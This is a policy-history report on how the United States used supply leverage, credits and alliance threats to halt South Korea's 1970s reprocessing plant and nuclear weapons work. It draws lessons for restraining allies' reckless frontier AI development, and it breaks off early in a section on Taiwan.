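# How Bloc Leaders Restrain Allies' Dangerous Programs: The Nuclear Record and Its Bearing on Frontier AI

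## What it means for a bloc leader to restrain an ally

During the Cold War, the United States repeatedly tried to stop its allies from acquiring nuclear weapons. How did that pressure work, when did it fail, and could a bloc leader use similar means today to stop a member from recklessly developing advanced artificial intelligence (AI)?

About thirty states have at least considered acquiring nuclear weapons since 1945, and more than half of them were aligned with the United States, according to *Atomic Assurance* (Lanoszka 2018), a study of alliances and proliferation. Britain and France built arsenals. West Germany and Japan acquired plants that can make bomb material but built no bombs. South Korea and Taiwan gave up suspect nuclear work under American pressure, slowly and after relapses.

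Forecasters in the 1960s expected dozens of nuclear powers. In *Never Say Never Again*, Levite argues that they were wrong mainly because the United States created a political climate that encouraged governments to forgo the bomb or rein in programs they had begun. Lanoszka gives American pressure less credit. He argues that alliances are fairly good at keeping a state from wanting nuclear weapons but much worse at ending a program that has already started.

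### Leaders, allies and their fears

A *bloc leader* is the strongest state in a group whose other members depend on it for protection or supplies. Those members are its *allies*, with or without a formal treaty. Lanoszka confines his main argument to treaty allies. The wider definition used here also includes Israel and Pakistan, which relied on the United States without NATO-style treaties, and Taiwan after its defence treaty ended.

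*Leverage* is anything the ally values that the leader can grant or withhold. Troops stationed on the ally's soil are the most visible form. Trade, aid, credit, support for the ally's currency, and the supply of nuclear fuel and technology also count. Lanoszka thinks economic and technological levers work better than military ones.

Two fears shape how both sides use this leverage. *Abandonment* is the leader's withdrawal of protection, which the ally fears and the leader may threaten. *Entrapment* is being drawn into an ally's conflict in which a state has little or no stake of its own. Snyder (1984), in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*, built a theory on these two ideas, which he credited to the political scientist Michael Mandelbaum. Backing an ally firmly risks entrapment because the ally may grow bolder, but holding back makes it fear abandonment. Peh, Park and Paik (2026),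 in *Navigating the Twin Risks in Alliance Security Dilemma*, explain that the weaker side usually fears abandonment more than entrapment because it needs the alliance more and has fewer alternatives. They also describe three crises over North Korea's nuclear program in which the weaker ally, South Korea, tried to restrain the United States.

Scholars disagree about how often entrapment happens. RAND's *Do Alliances and Partnerships Entangle the United States in Conflict?* reports that scholars had found no war that the United States fought because its commitment had emboldened an ally to behave aggressively. The debate revived in June 2025, when Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities and American forces joined in. According to The Strategist's *How allies pull the US toward nuclear conflict* (2025), some academics held that Israel had dragged the United States into the fighting. However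 often entrapment has happened, fear of it is reason enough for a bloc leader to care what weapons its allies are building.

Snyder also saw that restraint has the same structure as deterrence, except that the state threatens not to fight for an ally instead of threatening to use force against an enemy. The two aims conflict, since a firm, explicit commitment helps deter the enemy while a vague one gives the leader more bargaining power over the ally. Nuclear programs make this conflict worse, because a vague commitment is also one of the main reasons an ally might want its own bomb.

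A *bipolar* world is one that two great powers and their blocs dominate; a *multipolar* world has several independent great powers. In Snyder's account, a superpower in a bipolar world is so much stronger than its allies that they depend on it directly for their defence, whereas it depends on them only indirectly, through its interest in containing the rival superpower. Great powers of similar strength depend on one another more equally. Before 1914, for example, Britain could do little to reassure Germany for fear of losing France and Russia.

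### What counts as restraint

In his doctoral thesis, *Leashes or lemmings?*, Pressman (2002) defined alliance restraint as a diplomatic effort, actual or anticipated, by one ally to influence another not to start or continue a military policy. He studied British and American decisions over Iran in 1951, Indochina in 1954 and Suez in 1956, and concluded that capabilities, interests and clear communication together explained successful restraint better than power alone did. He also found that some states formed alliances expressly to restrain the new ally.

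Pressman's term covers any attempt to restrain an ally, whether or not it works. Judging the nuclear record also requires a term for the result, so this report uses *restraint* to mean that an ally cancels, suspends or never starts a program because of what the bloc leader does or offers. Cases where the ally held back for other reasons don't count, even if they look similar from outside.

Restraint works on the ally's decision, so it can last after the pressure ends if the reasons for the decision last. Sabotage stops or slows a program without changing anyone's mind. The familiar example is Stuxnet, malicious software that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. Pilat's *Exploring Nuclear Latency*, which summarises a 2014 workshop, reports that one participant thought Stuxnet had bought some time but might also have hardened Iran's resolve.

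Restraining an ally differs from denying technology to an enemy, which receives no protection from the state denying it and so has none to lose. A state can withhold technology for either purpose, but with an ally it normally offers terms on which supply will resume. Withholding without such terms is only denial, even between allies. For example, the United States kept major atomic secrets from Britain, its closest partner in the Second World War, and Britain built a bomb anyway.

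Restraint by a bloc leader is hardest to distinguish from an ally's own change of mind. Australia tried to acquire nuclear weapons because it doubted the military substance behind American promises, and cancelled the project when the Labor Party came to power. Lanoszka treats the cancellation as a domestic decision. Most cases have more mixed causes, and he allows that pressure from the leader may contribute without being decisive.

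The most successful restraint is also hard to observe, because an ally that expects opposition from its bloc leader may never start a program. Governments tend to impose sanctions in the hardest cases, where the prospect of them has already failed, so counting only open confrontations understates the leader's influence. It is equally easy to overstate that influence by crediting the leader with stopping programs that nobody intended to begin.

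### From reactor fuel to a bomb

A nuclear weapon needs either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. The South Korean and Taiwanese work that most alarmed Washington followed the plutonium route, which has five steps.

1. A reactor burns uranium fuel. Some of the uranium atoms absorb a neutron and turn into plutonium.
2. Operators remove the used fuel, which holds a little plutonium mixed with leftover uranium and intensely radioactive waste.
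3. Technicians working behind heavy shielding dissolve the used fuel in acid and separate out the plutonium chemically. This is *reprocessing*.
4. Metallurgists convert the plutonium into metal and shape it into a core.
5. Engineers surround the core with conventional explosives that squeeze it until a runaway chain reaction begins. The "Fat Man" bomb dropped on Nagasaki in 1945 was a device of this type.

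Any country with nuclear power has used fuel, which contains plutonium. The fuel is so radioactive that a state can extract the plutonium only in a shielded plant, a step called reprocessing. Once a state has separated plutonium, the remaining work takes little space and is hard for outsiders to observe. Reprocessing is therefore the last step at which a foreign government can expect to notice a program in time to act. It also has a civilian explanation, because reactors can reuse the plutonium as fuel.

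This is why Washington spent so much effort on one small plant. In the mid-1970s South Korea contracted to buy a reprocessing facility from France, which South Korean officials described as a laboratory for training and research. American diplomats replied that a year of uninterrupted operation could yield 20 kilograms of plutonium, enough for about three Fat Man bombs, according to declassified documents in *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976* (Burr, 2017). That figure is an upper limit because it assumes constant operation and enough used fuel, and the United States claimed a veto over reprocessing fuel from the reactors it had supplied.

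A South Korean official offered to open the plant to international safeguards and to American inspectors. Myron Kratzer of the State Department answered that the basic objection was to a "plutonium facility physically present" in South Korea, however good the safeguards. Inspectors can report that a government has seized its own plutonium only after the seizure has happened.

### What the treaty required

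The international rules left room for this dispute. The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, defines nuclear-weapon states as those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. In Article II, all other members promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons. Article III requires them to accept *safeguards*, the inspections and accounting that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nobody has diverted material from peaceful use. Article IV preserves every member's right to peaceful nuclear research and development.

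The NPT does not ban reprocessing. A member without nuclear weapons may own a plant, separate plutonium and store it, as long as it declares the material and lets inspectors count it. South Korea ratified the treaty in April 1975 without giving up its contract for a French reprocessing plant.

Safeguards are meant to give warning, but the amount of warning they give varies. In 1977 an advisory group proposed figures to the IAEA for how much missing material matters, how quickly inspectors should detect its loss, how likely they should be to detect it, and what rate of false alarms is acceptable. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, from the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, records that the agency accepted these figures as provisional guidelines, not requirements. The IAEA also has only a limited mandate over weapons work that involves no nuclear material,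 such as tests of the explosives. Members can also withdraw, which a Washington Institute monograph described as one path to an open dash for the bomb. It counted North Korea as the only member to have taken that path.

Inspectors have wider powers today. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states that year, and that 137 of them had also accepted an additional protocol, which gives the agency more information and access to more places. The agency could conclude that all nuclear material had remained in peaceful use in only 75 of those 137 states. For most of the others, it could confirm this only for the material that governments had declared.

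*Hedging* means keeping the means to build a weapon later while staying under the leader's protection. Levite places it between pursuing the bomb and giving it up. Participants at Pilat's workshop distinguished it from *latency*, which means having the necessary technology and skill, as many industrial countries do without any military purpose. One participant added that a hedging state also works on matters closer to the weapon. The participants recognised that the NPT permits both. A bloc leader that objects to an ally's hedging therefore has to rely on its own leverage, since the ally may be breaking no rule.

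### The argument and its premises

Applying this history to AI requires a few more terms. *Frontier AI* means the most capable general AI models of the day, which developers train on very large numbers of specialised chips. *Compute* means those chips and the calculations they perform to train or run a model. An *open-weight model* is one whose developer publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with enough chips can run or alter it. Frontier AI development is *reckless* when it lacks adequate safeguards and its risks fall largely on outsiders.

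A government whose laboratories might lose control of a dangerous AI system, or give attackers a powerful tool, has too little reason to be careful, because it keeps the profit and prestige while much of the harm falls on other countries. Safeguards can reduce that harm to a level that those countries might accept. Settling who decides which safeguards are adequate is harder than it was with plutonium, where both sides at least agreed on what a bomb was, and the bloc leader is hardly a neutral judge if its own companies compete with the ally's.

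The case for expecting a bloc leader to restrain its allies' AI programs then rests on six premises:

1. The leader can detect the program early enough to act.
2. The ally depends on the leader for something that it values and cannot easily replace.
3. The ally believes that the leader will carry out its threat.
4. The leader offers something in place of the program, such as protection, fuel or technology.
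5. A world of two blocs strengthens these conditions, because allies have nowhere else to go and the leader has more reason to watch them.
6. AI programs meet the same conditions as nuclear ones.

If the premises about detection, dependence, threats and offers hold, they explain why an ally would stop its program. The fear that a multipolar world would lack restraint also depends on the premise about two blocs. Extending the argument from plutonium to AI chips and models depends entirely on the final premise, so a reader could accept everything about the nuclear record and still reject the conclusion about AI.

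The nuclear cases test different premises. The South Korean case tests whether the ally depends on the leader, the Taiwanese case tests whether the leader can detect the program, and the Pakistani and Israeli cases test whether the leader will punish a state it needs. Lanoszka stresses that American interest in stopping proliferation varied with other goals. Wanting better relations with China made Washington firmer with Taiwan, while competing interests made it softer in other cases. The premise about two blocs draws on a theoretical tradition, associated above all with Kenneth Waltz, that considers bipolar alliances stable. Snyder warned that his version fitted NATO better than the Warsaw Pact and that alliances outside Europe worked somewhat differently, so it may apply less well to South Korea and Taiwan.

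### A simple stopping rule

A small calculation shows how the premises interact. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not a finding. Let *V* be the value of the program to the ally, *L* the loss that the leader threatens, *d* the chance that the leader detects the program, *c* the chance that it then carries out the threat, and *G* what it offers the ally for stopping. An ally that continues can expect *V* less the likely punishment, which is *d* × *c* × *L*. An ally that stops receives *G*. It therefore stops if

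*G* + *d* × *c* × *L* > *V*.

Suppose the program is worth 10 to the ally and the threatened loss is 40. The leader has an even chance of detecting the work (*d* = 0.5), and the ally puts the chance of punishment after detection at 0.4. Although the threatened loss is four times the program's value, the expected loss is only 0.5 × 0.4 × 40 = 8, so the ally continues. If the leader also offers something worth 3 for stopping, the total rises to 11, which exceeds the program's value, and the ally stops.

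The leader could get the same result without an offer by raising *c* above 0.5 or *d* above 0.625. Threatening a harsher punishment helps less when the ally doubts that the leader will notice or act. The effect of a threat depends on detection multiplied by credibility, so a leader with excellent intelligence but no will to punish gains nothing from its threats.

The rule's weakest point is that it treats *V* as fixed. If the ally wants a bomb because it fears abandonment, a threat to abandon it makes the bomb more valuable. If *V* rises from 10 to 12 in the example, the same threat and offer, together worth 11, are no longer enough. Restoring a security guarantee both benefits the ally and lowers *V*, because the ally then has less need for the program. Like Snyder's theory, the rule also assumes a single government that weighs gains against losses, so it cannot explain a case like Australia's,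 where an election changed the government.

Offering security assurances can also encourage hedging, since some states may hedge to win them, as Pilat's workshop noted. Lanoszka doubts that many allies bluff in this way, because a signal strong enough to worry the leader may also provoke the enemy.

The ally can also run a smaller, better hidden program. *How Nations Go Nuclear*, Shellenberger's interview with the political scientist Vipin Narang, sets out Narang's strategies by which states seek the bomb, which include hedging and hiding, and such a program combines the two. Suppose that it is worth only 6 to the ally but that the chance of detection falls to 0.2. The expected punishment then drops to 3.2, which leaves the ally 2.8. This is more than the 2 it would get from the full program and slightly less than the 3 it would get for stopping.

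But if the leader gives the ally the 3 in advance and the ally hedges in secret anyway, the ally can expect 5.8. A leader that wants the program to end, and not just continue secretly on a smaller scale, therefore has to keep inspecting afterward and be able to take back what it gave. South Korea continued to violate safeguards into the early 1980s, years after it had cancelled the French plant.

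## Leverage through supply: South Korea, 1974 to 1982

South Korea in the 1970s depended heavily on its bloc leader, the United States, which had promised by treaty to defend it, kept tens of thousands of troops there, and was supplying its first nuclear power station. Even so, American diplomats needed ten months, from March 1975 to January 1976, to talk its government out of buying a small French plant, and the weapons work behind the purchase continued after the contract was cancelled.

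### Why Park wanted the option

Park Chung-hee, a general who took power in a coup in 1961, ruled South Korea until his intelligence chief shot him in 1979. He was a close American ally and sent troops to fight in South Vietnam. In 1970 the Nixon administration nonetheless decided to withdraw a division, 20,000 of the 63,000 American troops in South Korea, and it left the following year. The State Department, in its official history of the period, judges that the withdrawal did limited damage to goodwill between the two countries. Burr, who edited the declassified collection on the case, cites research by the historian Se Young Jang, who calls the withdrawal a major catalyst of Park's decision to seek nuclear weapons. Both judgments may be right, since Park had good reason to stay on friendly terms with the Americans while he prepared for their departure.

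Other events also gave Park reason to fear for South Korea's security. North Korea attacked American and South Korean targets in 1968 and shot down an American reconnaissance plane in 1969, and Washington did not retaliate with force. Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger then opened talks with China without consulting Seoul, while members of Congress pressed for further troop cuts. In 1974 a pro-North Korean gunman killed Park's wife. The fall of Saigon in April 1975 was an alarming example of what could happen to an American ally, but at most it strengthened Park's resolve, because American officials had already noticed his nuclear program in autumn 1974.

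In June 1975 Park told *The Washington Post* that South Korea would have to start developing its own nuclear weapons if the United States removed its nuclear umbrella (Choi and Lee 2024, *The Falling-Out of Nuclear Suppliers*). In the terms of the stopping rule, he was saying that *V*, the value of the program to him, would rise as American protection fell.

The secret program was called the 890 Project. Burr dates its start to the early 1970s, but the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) reported in a 1978 study, summarised in the Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb*, that Park authorised work on a long-term nuclear option in late 1974. The disagreement is hard to settle because nobody is sure what became of Park's papers after his death, so historians have relied on American documents and interviews with retired officials. South Korea's foreign ministry released 170,000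 pages of its files in 2008. Yoon (2008) used them in *Park Sought to Develop Nuclear Weapons* to report that Park pursued the bomb until early 1976, when strong American opposition led him to drop the plan.

### What Washington knew

The first warning came in July 1974, when the American embassy in Seoul reported a "visceral feeling" that senior defence planners wanted to be able to make nuclear weapons eventually. By November, Kissinger, now secretary of state, had received a report that Park had told Korean journalists he had ordered scientists to build atomic bombs by 1977. American analysts thought 1980 more likely, and an interagency study in January 1975 estimated that South Korea could develop a weapon and the missiles to carry it within ten years. Meanwhile, a French diplomat confirmed that France was negotiating to sell reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan.

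The United States therefore needed little spying to find the plant, because Seoul was buying it from a foreign company and South Korean officials discussed it with the American ambassador. American analysts had to infer its purpose. Most concluded that Park wanted either a bomb or the ability to make one at short notice. The State Department's science bureau, where Myron Kratzer worked, was less sure. It thought he might be hedging, meaning preparing a capability to activate later, and asked how far the United States could legitimately press a member of the NPT to give up a small plant that was consistent on its face with peaceful use. The department's intelligence bureau replied that the distinction mattered little in practice, because either aim required the plant.

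### Securing the levers

American officials planned to secure every right they could claim over South Korean fuel before objecting to the plant itself.

The United States had a nuclear cooperation agreement with South Korea, and in 1975 American diplomats sent Seoul a note interpreting it as giving Washington a veto over the reprocessing of fuel used in American-supplied reactors. *Approach to South Korea on Reprocessing*, by Jan Lodal and David Elliott of the National Security Council staff, called this "our tortured interpretation". Washington also had practical leverage, because Kori-1, South Korea's first nuclear power station, was waiting for American fuel due in August. Officials planned to recommend an export licence for the fuel once Seoul had confirmed the veto. In an early July cable reproduced by the Wilson Center (2011), Ambassador Richard Sneider urged Washington to say firmly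 that it could not sell the fuel without that confirmation. Seoul accepted the interpretation later that month.

The veto reduced the amount of plutonium the plant could lawfully produce, but did not stop anyone from building it. Habib, Vest and Lord pointed out in *Approach to South Korea on Reprocessing* that South Korea might eventually find used fuel elsewhere.

Canada had similar leverage because it was negotiating to sell South Korea CANDU reactors, which American officials thought made it easier to divert used fuel than the American design did. Canada had supplied the reactor behind India's nuclear test of May 1974 and faced criticism at home for it. It therefore made ratification of the NPT a condition of the Korean sale, which is partly why Park ratified the treaty in April 1975. It also demanded its own veto over reprocessing. Opposition members of the Canadian parliament argued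 that the French plant could serve only to make weapons material. In July the Canadian ambassador told Sneider that the reactor sale might fall through if Seoul could not explain why it was buying the French plant.

France, the seller, asked for little in return for letting South Korea cancel. At talks in London, its representatives said that reprocessing was not very profitable and that they would not object as long as the French company, Saint-Gobain, recovered its costs of about $4 million. Lodal and Elliott could find no good way for Washington to pay. Members of Congress would see a direct payment as buying off the French, and Seoul was already unhappy about cuts in American military aid. Habib and his colleagues expected South Korea to pay because it stood to receive much more in reactor credits.

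Those credits gave Washington its greatest leverage. The Export-Import Bank, a government agency that finances purchases of American goods, planned to support Kori-2, a second reactor from the American manufacturer Westinghouse, with a $132 million loan and $117 million in credits and guarantees. The total of $249 million was more than sixty times what Saint-Gobain wanted. Washington had used the bank's lending to pressure Seoul before. Multinational Monitor (1982) quoted a 1969 cable in which Secretary of State William Rogers instructed the embassy to tell Korean officials informally that the bank would not put equivalent sums into other projects if a non-American supplier won the first reactor contract, which went to Westinghouse.

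Much of the threat in 1975 came from members of Congress. Thomas Rees, who chaired the House subcommittee responsible, wrote to the bank in June that his main concern was getting South Korea to commit not to acquire a reprocessing plant under its exclusive control. Without that commitment, he thought it "most inadvisable" to finance the reactor. An ally may doubt that a president will punish it, because the president wants other things from the alliance. The congressional condition removed some of that doubt, since American diplomats could truthfully say that the loan was likely to fail without the commitment, even if they wanted it to go through.

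Kissinger still turned down the first proposal to ask Seoul to cancel the plant, and his subordinates guessed that he feared putting undue pressure on an already uncertain ally. Lodal and Elliott had complained that the State Department's paper assumed the defence relationship could be kept separate from the nuclear dispute. They also noted that Seoul wanted long-term nuclear guarantees that Washington could not provide, and that it would still have reasons to build a bomb without the plant. Habib and his colleagues argued that the dispute would damage the alliance anyway if Washington let it run. They expected Park to continue the program even if the plant was cancelled, "probably on a more covert and delayed basis". In August Kissinger agreed to a limited approach in which Washington would ask Seoul to cancel the plant, warn that Congress might refuse the loan, and offer to support a reprocessing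 plant shared by several Asian countries.

### Two refusals

Sneider delivered the request that month to the minister of science, Choe Hyung-sup, who expressed surprise. Officials at the atomic energy institute were more resentful and questioned whether the United States could forbid Korea to enter a legitimate part of the nuclear business.

In the spring Sneider had advised a direct, early and firm approach, but by 4 September he was having doubts. He told Washington that taking the matter to Park would make a major confrontation inevitable, and that he preferred to wait for the official reply and then look for a compromise. The reply came four days later, when Acting Foreign Minister Lho Shin-yong rejected the request and said that cancelling would destroy his country's credibility with France. Sneider warned him that Seoul was jeopardising the loan for Kori-2 and possibly future American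 support.

Lho's main complaint was about Japan, which was buying a much larger reprocessing plant from France. Japan had not yet ratified the NPT, while South Korea had. In the cable reviewing these meetings, Sneider wrote that the difference in treatment "clearly sticks in Korea's craw". Choe concluded that the Americans did not trust his country.

American officials answered that Japan had planned its plant years earlier, when the economics looked better, and had a far bigger nuclear industry. They added that a plant in Korea was strategically different because Japan, as Sneider put it, "was not on the DMZ", the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas. These differences were real, but the treaty made no distinction on these grounds. State Department officials themselves counted about fifteen states without nuclear weapons that had small reprocessing plants or had declared plans to build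 them. Washington's fuller reason was its intelligence about Park's weapons program, which it would not share with Seoul. Choe had therefore read American motives correctly, and the diplomats had to defend their position without their strongest argument.

In October Deputy Secretary of State Robert Ingersoll met the South Korean ambassador in Washington, Hahm Pyong-choon, who argued that the plant was too small to matter. Ingersoll replied with the estimate of 20 kilograms of plutonium a year. Hahm conceded that the point was "devastating" and that his government might have to cancel if Washington insisted. He also warned Seoul about the wider risk to its relationship with the United States. This had no immediate effect. On 23 October Lho told Sneider that cancellation was impossible at this stage, and American officials learned that Park had been directly involved in the decision.

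### The November memorandum

Both refusals came after American officials had mentioned the loan. A mild threat to the credits had failed, and on 18 November Philip Habib, the assistant secretary of state for East Asia, and Winston Lord, the department's head of policy planning, asked Kissinger to choose what to do next. *Korean Reprocessing* (Habib and Lord, 1975) set out these options.

| Option | What Washington would do | Main objection |
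|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accept the plant, with American access and limits on stored plutonium | The United States would be vouching for a program that it distrusted, and Seoul could later cancel the limits |
| 2a | Ask Park for a pause of two or three years, while showing understanding of his interest in a weapons option | The United States would seem to condone the bomb |
| 2b | Ask for a five-year pause and say nothing about weapons | Park would have less reason to agree, and might expect American consent when the pause ended |
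| 3 | Demand cancellation and threaten to withdraw the Kori-2 credits, with help from Canada and France | Seoul might turn to French suppliers |
| 4 | Add to option 3 a request that France consider cancelling the sale | The request would advertise American weakness, and France might lose reactor orders |

Option 1 had a discouraging precedent. The United States had inspected Israel's reactor at Dimona, but Israel tightened its restrictions on the visits until the Americans chose to give them up. Habib and Lord also feared that if Americans supervised a plant, Seoul could demand that US troops stay indefinitely in return for its good behaviour.

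Sneider favoured option 2a, the only one that directly addressed Park's fear of abandonment. He wanted to tell Park that the United States did not expect to withdraw its nuclear protection and would discuss the possibility if it worried him. Habib and Lord thought the hint about a weapons option went against the spirit of the NPT, and perhaps its letter. They kept the plain five-year pause as a fallback. It would let Park retreat without humiliation, and they estimated it would delay a Korean bomb from the early to the mid-1980s.

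Their own choice was option 3, under which the United States would withdraw its request to Congress for the $249 million, confirm its veto over American fuel, and warn that future government cooperation on nuclear energy could suffer. It would not break existing contracts, such as the one to supply fuel for Kori-1, end private nuclear trade, or threaten the political and security relationship.

The alliance was less separate from the dispute than this suggests. The talking points attached to the memorandum instructed the ambassador to say that a perception that Korea could separate plutonium on its own "could seriously affect our political and security relationships". Formally, this was a prediction of how others, including members of Congress and neighbouring governments, would react, not a threat of action by Washington. Park, who had already watched one American division leave, probably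 did not draw that distinction.

Habib and Lord detected an "element of bluff" in Seoul's position and wanted to keep up the pressure until the Koreans faced the risks. They thought Seoul expected Washington to back down in the end and finance the reactors. In the stopping rule, this expectation is a low *c*, the chance that the leader carries out its threat. It would explain why a loss as large as $249 million had so little effect in September and October.

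### Why other suppliers mattered

The credits also had a weak effect because, as Habib and Lord warned, American leverage fell to the extent that South Korea could buy reactors elsewhere. French industrialists had just visited Seoul to discuss selling two, and a French sale could displace the planned American orders for Kori-5 and Kori-6, and perhaps Kori-2 as well.

The stopping rule can account for other suppliers. When the leader withdraws supply, the ally loses only the difference between the leader's terms and the next best terms on offer. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that American reactors and credit are worth 40 to Seoul and French ones are worth 30. The threatened loss is then 10. If detection is certain, as it nearly was with an open contract, and Seoul puts the chance of punishment at 0.4, the expected loss is 4, so Seoul would keep a program worth 10. Without the French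 alternative, the expected loss would be 16, and the same threat would make Seoul give the program up.

American officials needed France to give up the plant sale, but France also weakened their threat over the reactors because it was a competing supplier. They chose to leave the reactor market open. In December the State Department's *ROK Nuclear Reprocessing* (1975) instructed Sneider that the United States was not trying to exclude French companies from selling Korea reactors or ordinary fuel plants, and did not want to appear to seek a commercial advantage while Paris was cooperating. This made French help easier to obtain but gave up some of the leverage in the Kori-2 credits. Choi and Lee conclude more generally that Washington could not build its non-proliferation regime without first persuading its allies to give up the profits of exporting nuclear technology.

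The London suppliers' talks, in which the United States and six other exporting countries discussed common rules, helped only in part. The participants agreed to show special restraint over sensitive exports, including reprocessing plants, and to encourage plants shared by several countries. But West Germany and France had resisted stricter terms. Lodal and Elliott expected the resulting controls to be considerably looser than those Washington wanted for Korea, which might let Seoul cancel the French plant and then buy a German one within the rules. West Germany had already agreed to supply Brazil. Stopping South Korea therefore required France and Canada to go further than the common rules in this case.

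### From reactor credits to the alliance

Kissinger approved the strengthened approach on 2 December, while travelling in China with President Gerald Ford. He wanted Sneider to see the prime minister first and Park only if necessary. Officials in the State Department's politico-military bureau had argued for going straight to Park, because two attempts to spare him embarrassment had already failed.

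Sneider saw the prime minister on 8 December. Habib met Park in Seoul shortly afterwards, but he raised the matter with Park's chief aide, Kim Chong-yom, after the meeting. Sneider (1975), in *ROK Nuclear Reprocessing*, reported that Habib urged cancellation and that Kim promised to consider the American position very carefully. A South Korean vice minister then asked how far the United States would expand nuclear cooperation. Officials in Washington thought this might be a first sign of retreat, or an attempt to draw them into a long discussion of aid while Seoul merely postponed the plant.

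On 19 December they instructed Sneider to see Park as soon as possible and avoid long technical discussions with lower officials. Washington would discuss the details of its offer, including a commercial fuel-fabrication plant in Korea, only after Park had given assurances that he would abandon reprocessing. A face-saving concession was acceptable if Korean leaders needed one, but it too had to wait for the assurances.

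In the same cable, the question for Park was whether Korea would put at risk not only the American offer but also "mutuality of interest". That phrase is vague, and the cable did not mention troops, but the threat now went beyond credits and fuel. Only a month earlier, Habib and Lord had excluded threats to the security relationship from their plan.

South Korea soon reversed course. On 14 January 1976 Deputy Prime Minister Nam Duck-woo turned a conversation about economics to the French plant. The State Department's *ROK Nuclear Reprocessing* (1976) records him as saying that his government had come a long way towards reversing its position. He also welcomed an American delegation's visit, due on 22 January. According to the CIA's study, Park ended the negotiations with France that month to avoid friction in the alliance.

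Scholars still disagree about which lever decided the matter. Within about two weeks, the Americans made the threat to the credits explicit, broadened their warnings about the relationship, and got the message to Park's own office. Canada was pressing at the same time, and the Americans had an offer ready. The order of events suggests that the credits alone were not enough, since Seoul had heard about the loan in September and refused twice. The CIA's explanation, friction in the alliance, points to the broader threat. South Korea could buy reactors from France, but it could not get a replacement for the American army there. Cleary, in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making*, similarly finds that states are most likely to give up the technology when their leaders regard the American relationship as strategically vital and believe that fuel-making would endanger it.

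The harshest warning on record came after the French contract was cancelled. The journalist Don Oberdorfer reports in *The Two Koreas* that Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld told his South Korean counterpart in May 1976 that the United States would review its entire relationship with Seoul if it insisted on developing nuclear weapons. The plant was no longer at issue, so the warning must have concerned the rest of the program. The Nautilus Institute likewise describes an American threat to break the alliance. The United States had crossed the line that Habib and Lord drew in November 1975, with hints after about a month and an explicit threat after about six.

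### How long it lasted

Kissinger was pleased and agreed with the Canadian foreign minister, Allan MacEachen, that the allies had delivered a "knockout blow", according to the History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions*. Kori-2, the reactor that the credits were meant to finance, entered service in 1983.

Park suspended the weapons program only in December 1976, eleven months after he gave up the plant and, according to the CIA, under immense American pressure. Some of the activity continued even then. Habib and his colleagues had predicted this in the summer of 1975, as had Lodal and Elliott, who wrote that the incentives for a bomb would remain.

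The next American president strengthened those incentives. Jimmy Carter had promised in his 1976 campaign to bring home the American ground troops, and in 1977 he announced that they would leave over several years. That same year the South Korean foreign minister, Park Tong-jin, told the National Assembly that his country did not intend to build nuclear weapons but could make its own judgment, as a sovereign state, if its security required them. Carter met strong resistance from Congress and his own military advisers and shelved the withdrawal in 1979, after only a small part of the force had left. His plan weakened Washington's leverage. The threat of losing American protection had moved President Park Chung-hee, but with Carter planning to withdraw the troops for other reasons, Seoul could no longer count on keeping them by giving up nuclear weapons work.

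Park died in October 1979, and General Chun Doo-hwan seized power over the following months. The coup and his troops' killing of protesters in the city of Gwangju in May 1980 left him in a weak position. In February 1981 Ronald Reagan received him at the White House and assured him that the United States had no plans to withdraw its ground forces. Chun meanwhile dismantled much of what Park had built. His government merged the atomic energy institute with the body that Park had created to develop nuclear fuel, dropped "atomic" from the institute's name, and in 1982 dismissed hundreds of staff from the defence agency that had run the missile and weapons work. Chun may have made these cuts in return for American recognition, which is a reasonable inference from the timing, but they also served his aim of breaking up Park's networks.

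If this was an exchange, it was better than the one in 1976, because Chun received the promise that Park had lacked. That promise made the bomb less valuable to him, so Washington no longer had to rely on the threat alone.

South Korean scientists still carried out undeclared nuclear experiments after the closures. The government told the IAEA about them in August 2004, after accepting the additional protocol, and Mohamed ElBaradei, the agency's director general, gave its board the details that November. In 1982 scientists at a research reactor in Seoul had irradiated a small quantity of uranium and separated plutonium from it, about 0.7 grams by the government's estimate. In 2000 others had used lasers to enrich about 200 milligrams of uranium to an average of 10 percent, and in places to 77 percent, not far below the 90 percent usual in weapons. The government said that the scientists had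 acted without its authorisation.

ElBaradei called the failure to report this work a matter of serious concern, but noted that the quantities were not significant and that he had no sign that the experiments were continuing. The board did not refer the case to the UN Security Council. The plutonium weighed thousands of times too little for a bomb, so the disclosures are poor evidence of a surviving weapons program, though they do suggest that people kept the skill and curiosity after the organisation had gone. Time's *Radioactive Slips* reported that Kim Chul, who headed the 1970s reprocessing project, still kept what the magazine described as the only known copy of the project's blueprints in his study, and was still convinced that his country should own the technology.

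Seoul also kept seeking reprocessing by legal means. The United States and South Korea did not replace the one-sided terms of their 1974 cooperation agreement until 2015. *Expanding US-ROK Nuclear Cooperation* (Park Robyug, 2025) describes the new agreement as a shift away from those terms. The 2015 agreement recognises South Korean research on pyroprocessing, a method of treating used fuel in molten salt, and allows South Korea to send used fuel abroad for reprocessing.

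## Detection and repeated inspection: Taiwan, 1966 to 1988

Unlike South Korea, which was buying its reprocessing plant openly, Taiwan hid much of its nuclear work. Its leaders were also more willing to promise whatever Washington asked. They gave up a reprocessing plant in 1973, renounced reprocessing altogether in 1976, accepted much wider limits in 1977 and denied any interest in nuclear weapons in 1978. In 1988 American specialists arrived to dismantle a secret plant for separating plutonium.

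### From China's test to a Canadian reactor

China exploded its first nuclear device in October 1964. Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalist government, which had retreated to Taiwan after losing the Chinese civil war, still called itself the Republic of China and claimed the mainland. Thinking Taiwan's *Taiwan's Nuclear History* quotes cables in which American diplomats described Chiang as anxious that one attack could destroy the island and "obsessed" with the idea that American forces would not deter it. In 1966, according to Cheung's *How a CIA informant stopped Taiwan from developing nuclear weapons*, Chiang started a secret project at the Chungshan institute, a research body under the Defence Ministry.

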